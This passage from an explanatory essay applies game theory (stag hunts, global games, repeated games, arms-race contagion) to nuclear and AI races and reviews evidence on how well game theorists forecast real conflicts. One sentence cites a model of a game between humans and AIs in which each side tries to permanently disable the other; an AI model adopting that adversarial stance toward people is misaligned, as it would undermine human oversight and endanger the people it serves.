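When the payoff for doom is −9, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the risk passes 10 percent. The essay concludes that above this point an agreement is feasible in game-theoretic terms, and that the hard part is verification and assurance. According to the formula, at a risk of 11 percent each side would have to be 90 percent sure that the other would comply. A negotiator who knew only that the game was now a stag hunt might badly overestimate the chance of a deal.

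The payoff for losing also affects the required trust, though it doesn't affect where the stag hunt begins. With doom at −9 and a 20 percent risk, lowering the payoff for losing from −1 to −5 raises the required trust from 44 to 71 percent. People who stress how terrible a rival's victory would be are therefore right that it makes restraint harder.

If Plous's surveys were right, each superpower thought the other would most like to arm alone, so they might not have trusted each other enough to meet even a low requirement. A country that needs only 30 percent trust should still worry if its rival needs 90 percent, because the rival may attack out of fear.

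### Slight doubts about the payoffs

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance as a way to choose between equilibria. In a game where both players have the same payoffs, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose move is better for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to make either move. In a stag hunt, mutual restraint is risk-dominant if the required trust is below one-half, and mutual attack is risk-dominant if it is above. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare also define p-dominance, which replaces the even chance with any probability p. Mutual restraint is p-dominant for any p at or above the required trust.

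*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) showed that players can arrive at the risk-dominant outcome if each has a slight private doubt about the payoffs. The analyst then doesn't have to assume that a government believes the chance is even, which might seem arbitrary.

*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) gives an example in which two firms decide whether to invest. If both invest, each gets θ. A firm that invests alone gets θ − 1, and a firm that stays out gets 0. Investing is like holding back in a stag hunt, because it is risky unless the other does the same, and the required trust is 1 − θ. If θ is between 0 and 1 and both firms know its exact value, both investing and both staying out are equilibria.

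Now suppose each firm sees θ with a tiny error of its own:

1. A firm whose estimate is below 0 stays out, whatever the other does.
2. A firm whose estimate is just above 0 thinks the other is about as likely to have seen a lower number as a higher one. It therefore sees at least an even chance that the other will stay out. Investing would lose about 0.5 on average, so it stays out too.
3. This gives a firm with a slightly higher estimate the same reason to stay out. The argument continues upwards until the estimate reaches 0.5, where θ is large enough to make up for an even chance of investing alone.
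4. A similar argument runs downwards from 1, where investing is dominant.

Each firm therefore invests only if its estimate is above 0.5, however small the errors are. If θ is 0.4, neither invests, even though both would gain by investing together and may be almost certain of that.

The same reasoning makes the AI race look worse. Suppose doom is worth −9 and each side makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the risk. Racing is dominant when the risk is below 10 percent, and the chain of doubt extends racing to about 18 percent, where the required trust falls to one-half. Between 10 and 18 percent, restraint is an equilibrium if both sides know the risk exactly, but not if they have these small private doubts. Above 18 percent, restraint is still an equilibrium despite the doubts, but it isn't guaranteed. Guaranteeing it would require a similar argument that starts from a level of risk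 at which holding back is dominant and works downward, and this model has no such level unless doom is certain.

Risk dominance doesn't always determine which equilibrium is selected, either. In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner found that with more players or more moves, slight doubts about the payoffs still select a single outcome, but which one may depend on exactly how the players' errors about the payoffs are distributed.

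Attitudes to risk can also affect which equilibrium players reach. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) studies large populations of players who keep adjusting their behaviour. In the long run, sufficiently risk-seeking players settle on the equilibrium with the best payoffs, and sufficiently risk-averse ones settle on the one that protects them against the worst case. In a stag hunt the protective move is to attack, so caution can lead both sides to attack. But governments in a nuclear crisis don't have time to adjust repeatedly, so this is weak evidence about what they would do.

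### An arms race almost nobody wants

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found that uncertainty about a rival's payoffs can make an arms race inevitable, even if each government knows its own payoffs and both almost certainly prefer mutual restraint.

Each government in their model decides once whether to build new weapons. Only that government knows its cost of building, c, which may be political or moral as well as financial. If neither builds, each gets 0. A government that builds loses c, and it also gains µ if the other doesn't. A government that doesn't build loses d if the other does.

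Suppose d is 10, µ is 0.08, and each government's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Only 1 percent of possible governments have a cost below 0.08, and these build whatever the rival does. But a 1 percent chance of facing one of them leads governments with costs up to 0.18 to build as well. That raises the chance of facing a builder to 2.2 percent, which leads governments with slightly higher costs to build too. The chance rises to 3.8 percent, then 5.7, and after 14 steps of this reasoning every possible government builds, so there is no equilibrium in which any government holds back.

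Risk dominance does not explain this result. If two governments with a cost of 7 knew each other's costs, each would need to be only 30 percent sure of the other's restraint to hold back, so restraint would be risk-dominant. Both build here because neither knows the other's cost.

The contagion reaches everyone if, for every cost c, the share of possible governments with cost c or less is at least c/d. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. The condition fails if governments with low costs are rare enough. Suppose 95 percent of possible governments have costs between 6 and 8, and the rest are spread evenly below 6. The contagion then stops with fewer than one in a thousand building, and restraint is an equilibrium again, alongside the arms race. The contagion also can't happen if one government's preferences are common knowledge. So the analyst needs to know the range of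 each side's guesses about the other, as well as the probability that the other is aggressive.

Baliga and Sjöström then let the governments talk before they decide whether to arm. Talking may not help, because every government wants its rival to stay unarmed and would say whatever achieved that. Even if tough governments admitted to being tough and peaceful ones said they were peaceful, the arms race would still be certain.

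A less obvious pattern works, in which the toughest and the most peaceful governments both send a conciliatory message and those in between send an aggressive one. If both messages are aggressive, neither side builds. If the messages differ, both sides build. If both are conciliatory, the toughest governments build and the most peaceful don't.

The governments in between accept this because they care most about matching their rival's action, and sending an aggressive message removes their uncertainty about what the rival will do. Their message also keeps them from spreading fear to the others, because once they have identified themselves, the remaining governments are either peaceful or, in rare cases, very tough. If governments that always build are rare enough, talking reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

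The drawback is that a peaceful government sometimes trusts a tough one. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the naval agreement of 1935, in which Hitler promised to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of the British fleet, a promise he later broke. They also say that talk doesn't help if the advantage of striking first is large, because the game is then more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma.

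The hopeful result needs as much scrutiny as a grim one. The game with talks also has an equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages and arm, and another in which the messages matter but peace results only about half the time. The model therefore shows only that talks can prevent this kind of arms race.

### When do more weapons keep the peace?

In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008; final version 2010), Chassang and Padró i Miquel asked why nuclear weapons seem to have helped keep the Cold War from becoming open war, while semi-automatic weapons seem to fuel civil wars in Africa. In their model, two groups choose between peace and a surprise attack, and R is the value of lasting peace.

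If both groups know all the payoffs, peace is possible whenever R is at least T. More weapons then always help preserve peace, because they make war worse even for the side that starts it, which lowers T. If the groups have slight private doubts about the benefits of peace, peace survives only if restraint is risk-dominant, meaning that R − T is greater than P − S. More weapons can then do harm, because they may lower S, the victim's payoff, much faster than P.

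Some invented numbers show how this could happen.

| Weapons on both sides | R | T | P | S | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spears | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 33% |
| Machine guns | 10 | 7 | 3 | −2 | 63% |
| Large nuclear arsenals | 10 | −95 | −99 | −100 | 1% |

Peace is an equilibrium in every row if both sides know the payoffs. If they are slightly unsure of the payoffs, peace is still an equilibrium in the first and third rows but not in the second, where machine guns have made it far more dangerous to be caught unprepared.

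The nuclear result depends on the assumption that, with very large arsenals, it makes almost no difference to a country whether it attacks at the same time as its enemy or is hit first. If a surprise attack could destroy most of the victim's missiles, the payoff from being hit first (S) might be far below the payoff from simultaneous attack (P), and nuclear weapons could be as destabilising as the machine guns. The model was built to explain the contrast between the Cold War and African civil wars, so that contrast isn't independent evidence for it.

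Chassang and Padró i Miquel found that when there is doubt, unequal strength can also calm both sides, although it is commonly thought dangerous because it tempts the stronger one. The stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker has little to gain from making one. When the two sides' payoffs differ, peace survives slight doubts if the product of their R − T values exceeds the product of their P − S values. Suppose two equal groups each have R − T = 2 and P − S = 3. Peace fails, because 4 is less than 9. Now suppose one group becomes stronger, so that R − T is 1 for it and 5 for its rival, and P − S drops to 0.5 for both. Peace survives, because 5 is more than 0.25. The weaker side still needs enough weapons to make an unprovoked attack on it unattractive.

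The other case concerns peacekeepers who arrive late. If both sides know all the payoffs, a promise to end the fighting after a delay encourages war, because the prospect of a long war was part of what deterred them from starting one. If they are slightly unsure of the payoffs, the promise can help prevent war by making it less disastrous to be attacked first.

Military technology can also change which game the players are in. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) finds that expecting an attack makes a player more inclined to attack only if the losses from conflict are small and the advantage of moving first is large. Otherwise, as in chicken, it makes a player less inclined to attack, and a player who is confident that the other side will hold back is tempted to attack.

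### Choosing the outcome by choosing the beliefs

The models with slight doubts can select one of several equilibria, but which one they select can depend on the kind of doubt. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) proved a general version of this for rationalizable actions in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*.

A player's rationalizable actions are those that survive repeated deletion. Each round removes every action that isn't a best reply to any belief about which of their remaining actions the other players will take, until there are none left to remove. Only attacking survives in a prisoner's dilemma, while both attacking and holding back survive in a stag hunt.

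Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate their theorem with a version of Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game. In this version, the same two firms face a θ of either 0.4 or −0.4, with equal probability, and only the first firm learns which. If θ is 0.4, the first firm's computer sends a message, the second firm's computer confirms it, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 50 percent chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

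If the second firm hears nothing, it thinks θ is probably −0.4 and stays out. If the first firm sends a message and gets no reply, it thinks there is a two in three chance that the message never arrived. Since θ is 0.4, the first firm would invest only if it thought the second was at least 60 percent likely to invest. It puts that chance at 33 percent at most, so it stays out too. The same argument applies after any number of messages, so neither firm ever invests.

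If we change −0.4 to 1.2, a value at which investing is dominant, and keep everything else the same, every firm now invests. A second firm that hears nothing thinks θ is probably 1.2, so it invests. A first firm that gets no reply therefore thinks there is a two in three chance that the other will invest, which is more than the 60 percent it needs, so it invests too.

After 20 messages, firms in either version know that θ is 0.4, know that the other knows it, and so on through about 20 levels. An analyst who asked them about all those levels could not tell the two versions apart, yet the outcome depends on a possibility that both firms have ruled out.

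Weinstein and Yildiz proved a similar result for a very broad class of games. Suitable small changes in the players' beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, can make any rationalizable action the only rationalizable one. A rule for choosing among equilibria, such as risk dominance or picking the best outcome for both players, therefore gives a prediction that survives every such change only if the prediction already held for all the rationalizable actions.

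This does not prove that anything can happen, because in the e-mail game the misleading possibility was as likely as the truth at the start. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that if that possibility had to be unlikely from the outset, a nearby model could select only the risk-dominant outcome, which here is staying out. They think their own approach is better when the players had no commonly known starting point, which may well be true of two governments in a crisis.

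Their theorem also assumes that each action could be dominant in some possible circumstances. Penta (2013) argues that this makes the test unnecessarily demanding in many settings, because the analyst must relax everything the players commonly know about the payoffs. For example, if both governments know that neither would hold back once it was sure of an attack, the analyst doesn't need to consider beliefs in which one of them might hold back.

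If a game has only one rationalizable outcome, small changes in the players' beliefs do not change it. So if the evidence shows that T is well above R and P is well above S, mutual attack remains the outcome under small changes in either beliefs or payoffs. In a stag hunt, mutual attack is only one of the outcomes that beliefs could produce. An analyst who has found that equilibrium still needs evidence of how much the two sides trust each other before predicting an attack, let alone recommending one.

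## Repeated play and moves that end the game

Each side in a one-round prisoner's dilemma should attack, but most rivals meet more than once. A government that breaks an agreement this year can expect a response next year, and fear of that response may make it keep the agreement. This common objection to grim one-round results is a good one as long as the victim will still be able to respond.

### How the future can restrain players

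Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 1), and each can see what the other did in every earlier round. Both play grim trigger, which means they hold back until someone attacks, then attack in every round after that.

Let d be the weight a player gives the next round compared with this one. It is below 1 if the player is impatient or thinks there may be no next round. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the mathematics is much the same for either reason. If the other player follows grim trigger:

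- Holding back forever is worth R + dR + d²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − d).
- Attacking now is worth T + dP/(1 − d), because the player gets T once and P from then on.

Holding back is at least as good when

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, the threshold for d is 1/2. An attacker gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round, and at d = 1/2 those later losses add up to 1 after discounting. The threat is credible because once both players are attacking, neither can gain by stopping alone. A stronger temptation requires more patience, so if T were 12, d would have to be at least 0.9.

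Permanent punishment is risky if players make mistakes. If there is a 2 percent chance in each round that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated, peace is more likely than not to collapse within 35 rounds. Players could instead attack for two rounds and then forgive, but this milder threat deters cheating only if d is at least about 0.62. A single round of punishment is never enough with these payoffs, because the loss comes later and so weighs less than the gain.

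### What the folk theorem promises

Grim trigger is one case of a general result called the folk theorem. If play has no known end and the players are patient enough, any average payoffs the game can produce are possible in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold it to. In our prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 2, because a player who always attacks never gets less.

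Early versions of the theorem allowed threats that nobody would want to carry out. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that, with two players, the theorem also holds for subgame perfect equilibria, which rule out such threats. With three or more players, they needed a further condition, which lets the players reward those who carry out a punishment. The condition fails, for instance, if all the players always receive the same payoff. The theorem also requires players to see each other's past moves and to face the same game in every round.

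The theorem shows that restraint is possible but doesn't predict it. Attacking in every round is still an equilibrium, and so are some very unequal arrangements. For example, if A attacks in four rounds out of ten while B always holds back, A averages 3.4 per round and B averages 2.2. A patient B may accept this because open conflict would give it only 2.

Repetition in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt between two plans, grim trigger and always attacking. The formula for required trust then gives (1 − d)/d. A player with d = 0.6 should follow grim trigger only if it is at least 67 percent sure that the other player will. With d = 0.9, it needs to be only 11 percent sure.

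### A known last round

If both players know there will be exactly ten rounds, the argument for restraint fails. Nobody can punish an attack in round ten, so both attack then. An attack in round nine can't make round ten worse, so both attack in round nine too, and so on back to the first round. The same reasoning applies in Selten's chain store game.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument also works when the players don't know the exact number of rounds, as long as they have common knowledge of an upper limit or know that, from some round on, the chance of another round will stay very low. The second case could matter for AI. If two countries could foresee that AGI would almost certainly end their race soon after a particular year, restraint would fail in that year and, by the same reasoning, in every year before it. But they would have to agree on the forecast,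 know that they agreed, and keep trusting each other's reasoning even after years of restraint that contradicted it.

Restraint can become rational again when a player has slight doubts about its opponent. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) supposed that one player gives a small probability to the other being committed to tit for tat, which means holding back at first and then copying the opponent's last move. If the second player is actually rational, attacking would reveal that it isn't committed, and both would then attack until the end. It therefore does better to imitate tit for tat until the end is near, and the first player has good reason to hold back too.

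They proved that the number of rounds with any attack has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. With our payoffs, and excluding equilibria that both players could improve on, attacks can occur only in about the last 83 rounds if the chance of tit for tat is 10 percent, or about the last 803 if it is 1 percent. These limits are loose. In one example where tit for tat is certain, the formula allows attacks in the last ten rounds, though they should occur only in the last one. Even so, the proof gives little assurance to two governments that expect to face five crises.

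Cooperation also depends on what the players doubt about each other. Kreps and colleagues found that if the only doubt is whether the other player may prefer mutual restraint to attacking alone, long cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, and it requires both players to have this doubt. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that an analyst can produce any outcome the folk theorem allows by choosing which unlikely type of player to include. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation In Repeated Games*, proved that cooperation also becomes possible with even a tiny departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds.

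Laboratory evidence suggests that people cooperate in games with a known end. Andreoni and Miller tested the tit-for-tat model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and concluded that it appears to predict behaviour well. But their players could always respond in the next round, and the victim of a nuclear strike might not be able to.

### When an attack removes the rival

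Suppose a lone attack removes the rival for good with probability k, and the winner then receives T in every later round. If the rival survives, both sides attack from then on and receive P. The condition for restraint becomes

d(1 − k) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The factor 1 − k is there because only a surviving rival can punish. The table uses the usual payoffs and assumes that a removed player gets S forever and that simultaneous attacks remove nobody.

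| Chance that an attack removes the rival | Patience needed for restraint | Trust required if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | d at least 0.50 | 11% |
| 20% | d at least 0.63 | 39% |
| 40% | d at least 0.83 | 85% |
| Above 50% | No amount is enough | Restraint is not an equilibrium |

An analyst who appeals to repetition therefore has to estimate k. For both superpowers, k was presumably close to zero after the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union could retaliate against any attack. In Salib and Goldstein's game between humans and AIs, every attack is an attempt to disable the other side permanently, so k could be high and the prospect of future dealings might not restrain either side.

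The result also depends on what victory is worth. If war damage leaves the winner with 2.5 a round afterwards, less than the 3 it had in peace, a player with d above two-thirds should hold back even if its attack is certain to remove the rival. Eisenhower's doubts about winning a nuclear war seem to fit this case.

Patience can make war more likely. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, studied rivals who can't make lasting agreements to disarm and for whom winning a war brings a lasting advantage. Suppose two states split an income of 6 a year equally and each spends 1 on arms, leaving it with 2. A war wipes out this year's income, but afterwards the winner keeps all 6 and no longer needs arms. If each state has an even chance of winning and values next year's income at d times this year's, war is worth an average of 3d a year, against 2 for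 armed peace, so a state prefers war when d is above two-thirds. If the states could trust each other to stay disarmed, peace would be worth 3 a year to each and war would never be better.

McBride and Skaperdas tested the idea in a laboratory game where subjects chose between a guaranteed settlement and a risky conflict. They chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue. This doesn't contradict the folk theorem, because a loser who can't fight again can't carry out the punishments the theorem relies on.

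These models may help explain why states so rarely disarm even though they deal with each other for centuries. *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) points out that history has cycles of peace, arms races and war but few long periods of disarmed peace. In the model from *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018), states can agree to limit their arms, but only down to a level set by the temptation to attack. Military technology can change that level. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) found that a shift from an extreme defensive advantage to an extreme offensive one can move a repeated game out of its peaceful equilibrium.

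### A race that could end in any round

AGI could end a race without anyone attacking. In addition to their one-round game, Abraham and colleagues modelled a race in which two countries choose between the baseline and accelerated pace in each round. The probability that a round passes without AGI is p. If AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs of the one-round game and play ends.

In each round without AGI, the countries earn benefits such as returns on ordinary AI products. Each country gets C if both keep to the baseline and D if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets F. As before, A and B are the values of coming first and second, x is a slower country's chance of coming first, and c is the shared danger. G is (0.5 − x)(A − B), the value of the extra chance of winning that a country gets by accelerating alone.

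If each country has to choose one pace and keep to it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − p)/p)(G − c) < C − F

Without any benefits along the way, this condition reduces to c > G, as in the one-round game. Extra rounds alone change nothing because neither country can respond to the other. If the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma (G > c), the condition holds only if the baseline pace brings more benefits along the way than accelerating alone does.

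If the countries can respond, they can use grim trigger, and restraint is then an equilibrium when

c + (p/(1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)G + p(F − D)

The left side is what a cheater loses. Both countries will accelerate from then on, which exposes the cheater to the danger c and replaces C with D in every round without AGI. On average there are p/(1 − p) such rounds. The right side is what the cheater gains, which is a better chance of winning if AGI arrives in this round and one round of the lone racer's benefits if it doesn't.

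With the earlier values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, G equals 1.6. If c is only 0.5, the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows when grim trigger can support restraint.

| Benefits in each round without AGI | 80% chance of AGI per round | 50% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Yes |
| 1 for mutual restraint, 1 for racing alone, 0 for mutual racing | No | Yes | Yes |
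| 1 for mutual restraint, 1.2 for racing alone or together | No | No | No |

A country that cheats in the round when AGI arrives escapes punishment. The threat of later punishment is therefore weak if AGI is likely to arrive in any given round. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the benefits collected before it arrives can outweigh the final prize, but they support restraint only if mutual restraint has a higher payoff than mutual racing. In the last row, mutual racing has the higher payoff, and a longer race makes restraint harder to sustain.

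A low chance of AGI in each round can make cooperation harder in Abraham and colleagues' model, although they list it among the conditions that make cooperation easier. Suppose each country has to stick to one pace, c is 3, and a lone racer earns 0.5 more per round than it would under mutual restraint. Restraint is an equilibrium if the chance of AGI is 50 percent per round but not if it is 10 percent, because at 10 percent the countries care more about the extra income than about the danger.

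The distance to the prize also matters in an earlier model with a fixed finish line. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who tend to copy successful strategies. Some always follow safety rules, some never do, and some play a version of tit for tat. The prize is worth 10,000, and each step towards it brings a benefit of 4. If the race takes 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, and the rule-breakers' speed matters more than any response from the others. If the race takes a million steps, the prize is worth 0.01 per step, and tit for tat helps keep development safe even when monitoring is poor.

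Suppose ignoring safety makes a developer in the short race 1.5 times as fast. When the risk of disaster from unsafe development is above 33 percent, developers do better on average if everyone is safe, but safe behaviour prevails only above 78 percent. Han and colleagues warn that publicity about AGI being close could make developers less careful.

### Why repetition made Root's race worse

Root found that repetition made competition between the United States and China more intense. Repetition alone can't do this, because a player in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma can get at least P, the payoff when both sides attack, in every round by always attacking. No equilibrium can therefore give it a lower average than the one-round game does. Repetition can make the outcome worse only if something carries over from one round to the next.

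The likely cause is the assumption that a breakthrough gives one country a lasting advantage, as Root's "wonder weapons" would. Suppose sabotaging a restrained rival is worth 2.5 this round, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so the one-round game is a stag hunt. If sabotage also has an 80 percent chance of producing a lead worth 4 in every later round, and otherwise leads to mutual sabotage worth 2, its average value is 2.5(1 − d) + 3.6d. This is above 3 when d is more than about 0.45, so mutual restraint, which is an equilibrium in the one-round game, is no longer one for countries that care this much about the future.

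Whether repetition helps or harms therefore depends on how long a lead lasts and whether the country behind can still respond. If that country could copy the wonder weapon within a year, most of the lasting gain from sabotage would disappear, and the threat of retaliation could again deter sabotage.

### Slow detection and visible preparations

So far, the victim has discovered an attack or a broken agreement after one round. If discovery takes m rounds, the cheater collects T throughout and has m chances to remove its rival. The condition for restraint becomes

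(d(1 − k))ᵐ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

where k is now the chance of removing the rival in each round.

| Rounds before discovery | Patience needed if k = 0 | Patience needed if k = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 14 | 0.95 | No amount is enough |

A 5 percent risk of removal per round adds up to about a 51 percent chance over 14 rounds of undetected cheating. Faster detection can therefore make an agreement workable even if nobody's aims have changed. Abraham and colleagues stress that punishment works only if countries can tell when a rival isn't cooperating.

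A decisive move that takes many visible steps to prepare is much less dangerous than one that comes without warning. A disarming nuclear strike might take less than an hour, but the attacker would first spend years building accurate missiles, tracking the enemy's submarines and developing defences. If the rival notices these preparations early, it can respond while it still has all its weapons. A model that begins with the strike leaves out the earlier rounds in which the rival could have responded.

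The argument from a known last round doesn't apply here in the same way. In a ten-round game, round ten arrives whatever the players do before it. But in a visible build-up, a player can make the last move only after completing the earlier steps, and its rival can match those steps or make them useless. For example, a country that sees its missile silos becoming vulnerable can put more missiles on submarines.

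The rival needs a response milder than war. If its only option is to attack first, early warning gives it more time for a preventive strike. It also has to recognise the steps for what they are, which may be harder with AI than with missiles, because a computing cluster that trains commercial models can also train a system intended to give one country a decisive lead. Abraham and colleagues model an AGI race in which the chance of AGI is the same in every round, so the countries get no warning that the end is near. The researchers suggest letting that chance change as knowledge builds up. This would make the model more realistic, but it could also bring back the problem of a known last round if both countries could see the end coming and neither could delay it.

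## How well do analysts choose and use game models?

Choosing the wrong game can reverse a recommendation, but few researchers have tested how often trained people choose the right one.

Scholars disagree about which game Schelling had in mind for nuclear deterrence. Zagare says it was chicken. Amadae says that Schelling assumed both superpowers wanted to coexist peacefully, but that he settled on the prisoner's dilemma because the stakes were high and each side was unsure of the other's intentions. Schelling's own paper on surprise attack uses the payoffs of a stag hunt.

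### Green's forecasting tests

Kesten Green, a researcher in New Zealand, emailed 474 addresses, mostly of game theorists, to ask for evidence that game theory predicts the outcomes of real conflicts. He got 18 replies, and none contained substantive evidence. His own test appeared in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002). Participants read about a real conflict that they were unlikely to recognise, then picked from a short list the decision they thought the parties had made. He compared three groups:

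- **Game theorists.** Green approached 558 by email, and 21 took part. They made 99 forecasts and could use any knowledge of game theory they thought relevant.
- **Unaided judges.** These were 290 people, mostly students, with no special knowledge of the conflicts. They made 207 forecasts.
- **Role-players.** These were 933 people, again mostly students, who took the parts of the people involved and acted out the dispute, often for up to an hour. Each group's decision counted as one forecast, for a total of 158.

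Averaged over six conflicts, the game theorists were right 37 percent of the time, the unaided judges 28 percent and the role-players 64 percent. Picking at random would have been right 27 percent of the time.

The game theorists owed their lead over the unaided judges to one case, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a controversial drug called Panalba. They got 84 percent of their forecasts for that case right. But the drug's consumers had no representative in the case, so the board had nobody to bargain with. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) recalculates the averages without Panalba. The game theorists' accuracy dropped to 28 percent, about the same as chance, while the role-players still got 61 percent right.

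Some commentators suggested that game theory might be better suited to other kinds of conflict. Green therefore looked at the kinds that game theorists had chosen to make predictions about, and added three new cases. The table shows the combined results, excluding Panalba, from *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005).

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-players |
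|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| One telephone company tries to take over another | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel managers argue over buying new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
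| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **31%** | **31%** | **62%** |

The role-players did best in all eight conflicts. If the role-players and game theorists were equally good, the role-players would beat the game theorists in all eight about once in 256 tries. The game theorists beat the unaided students in five conflicts and lost to them in three. Game theorists with more than five years' experience did no better than those with less.

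This contradicts what people expect. When Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how accurate each method would be, the median guesses were 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for role-players.

Of the eight cases, the water dispute is the closest to the subject of the earlier sections. In 1975 Syria was filling the reservoir behind a new dam, Iraq was losing water, and both countries were massing troops on the border. Six of the eight game theorists correctly predicted that Syria would release more water, rather than that Iraq would declare war or bomb the dam. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one crisis.

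Conflict experts had similar trouble. In Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), those who relied on their own judgement forecast correctly about a third of the time, while those who compared the case with similar past conflicts in a structured way did so 45 percent of the time.

### Did Green test game theory?

Fewer than one in twenty of the game theorists Green approached took part. Armstrong argues that this should have helped the group's results, since volunteers are likely to be the most interested. But ten of those who refused said that game theory wasn't appropriate for these problems or that they had too little information. Green's scoring gives no credit for recognizing when not to use a model, which is part of choosing one well.

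He didn't pay the game theorists, though they knew he would publish their names. Armstrong cites a review of ten studies that found little evidence that money improves this kind of forecast. The game theorists who spent longer on the task didn't seem to do better either.

A more serious problem is that many of the game theorists may not have used much game theory. Green asked them how they had reached their predictions, and five economics students rated how far the answers applied the theory, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating was 2.2. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48 percent of the time, against 33 percent for the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Green accepts there is no evidence that any of them built a formal model, so he tested game theorists' judgement, not game theory itself.

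That judgement still matters, because someone has to choose the game before anyone can solve it. But a wrong forecast doesn't show what caused the error. A game theorist who failed to predict the nurses' settlement may have misjudged what the nurses wanted, left out the mediator or just guessed.

The multiple-choice format also gave forecasters a list of possible decisions to consider, which analysts would otherwise have to identify themselves. For six of the eight conflicts, the list was written after the conflict was over. In three of the conflicts, most of a panel of five raters thought that no option fully matched what had happened. Green then had the raters score each option for how useful it would have been as a forecast. The role-players averaged 6.6 out of 10, the game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1, so the ranking doesn't depend on a strict definition of "correct".

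The study was not very independent. Armstrong supplied four of the original six conflicts and much of the role-play data. By his own account, he also told Green in advance that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to reviewers' concerns. Armstrong and Green have both called on supporters of game theory to repeat the work.

Role-playing doesn't avoid the problem of choosing a model either. *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a student's summary of the debate, reports an argument by one commentator, Bolton, that designing a role-play requires knowledge of game theory. Someone has to decide which roles to include and what each player knows. If a role-play of a nuclear crisis left out the officers who check warnings, it would have the same gap as a game model without them.

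The same summary describes Bolger and Wright's review of 20 studies of expert judgement. Experts did well in six of the studies and poorly in nine. The six were in fields such as weather forecasting and bridge. Bolger and Wright concluded that performance depends partly on whether people can learn good judgement from the task. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but no strategist has had that kind of practice with nuclear war or a race to AGI.

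### Bueno de Mesquita's 90 percent

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has a much better reported record. His computer models predict how bargaining will end from experts' estimates of what each participant wants, how much influence it has and how much it cares. *The New Nostradamus*, a magazine profile, credits him with more than 2,000 predictions. It reports that the CIA compared his model with its own analysts on issues still undecided, and that Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, found the model accurate 90 percent of the time.

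Feder was not a detached judge of the model. According to *Mathematical Fortune-Telling*, he had used it well over a thousand times and found that it was right whenever its predictions differed from the experts'. But the agency has kept the dates of some predictions secret, so outsiders can't easily check them.

A score of 90 percent also means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Feder wrote in *Factions and Policon* (1995) that the CIA's traditional forecasts were also accurate about 90 percent of the time, but that the model's predictions were more precise and hit the "bull's eye" twice as often. If both methods had the same overall accuracy, the model can't have won many clear disagreements on the same questions, and those it won were probably mostly about details.

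*A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) compares a newer model with several alternatives on European Union data, and the newer model did better in most of the tests. Bueno de Mesquita called these tests preliminary, and he was judging his own model, but a comparison with competitors on the same data is more informative than a success rate alone. He has also welcomed forecasting tournaments as a way to improve the method, according to Cato Unbound's *The Tests Are Underway* (2011).

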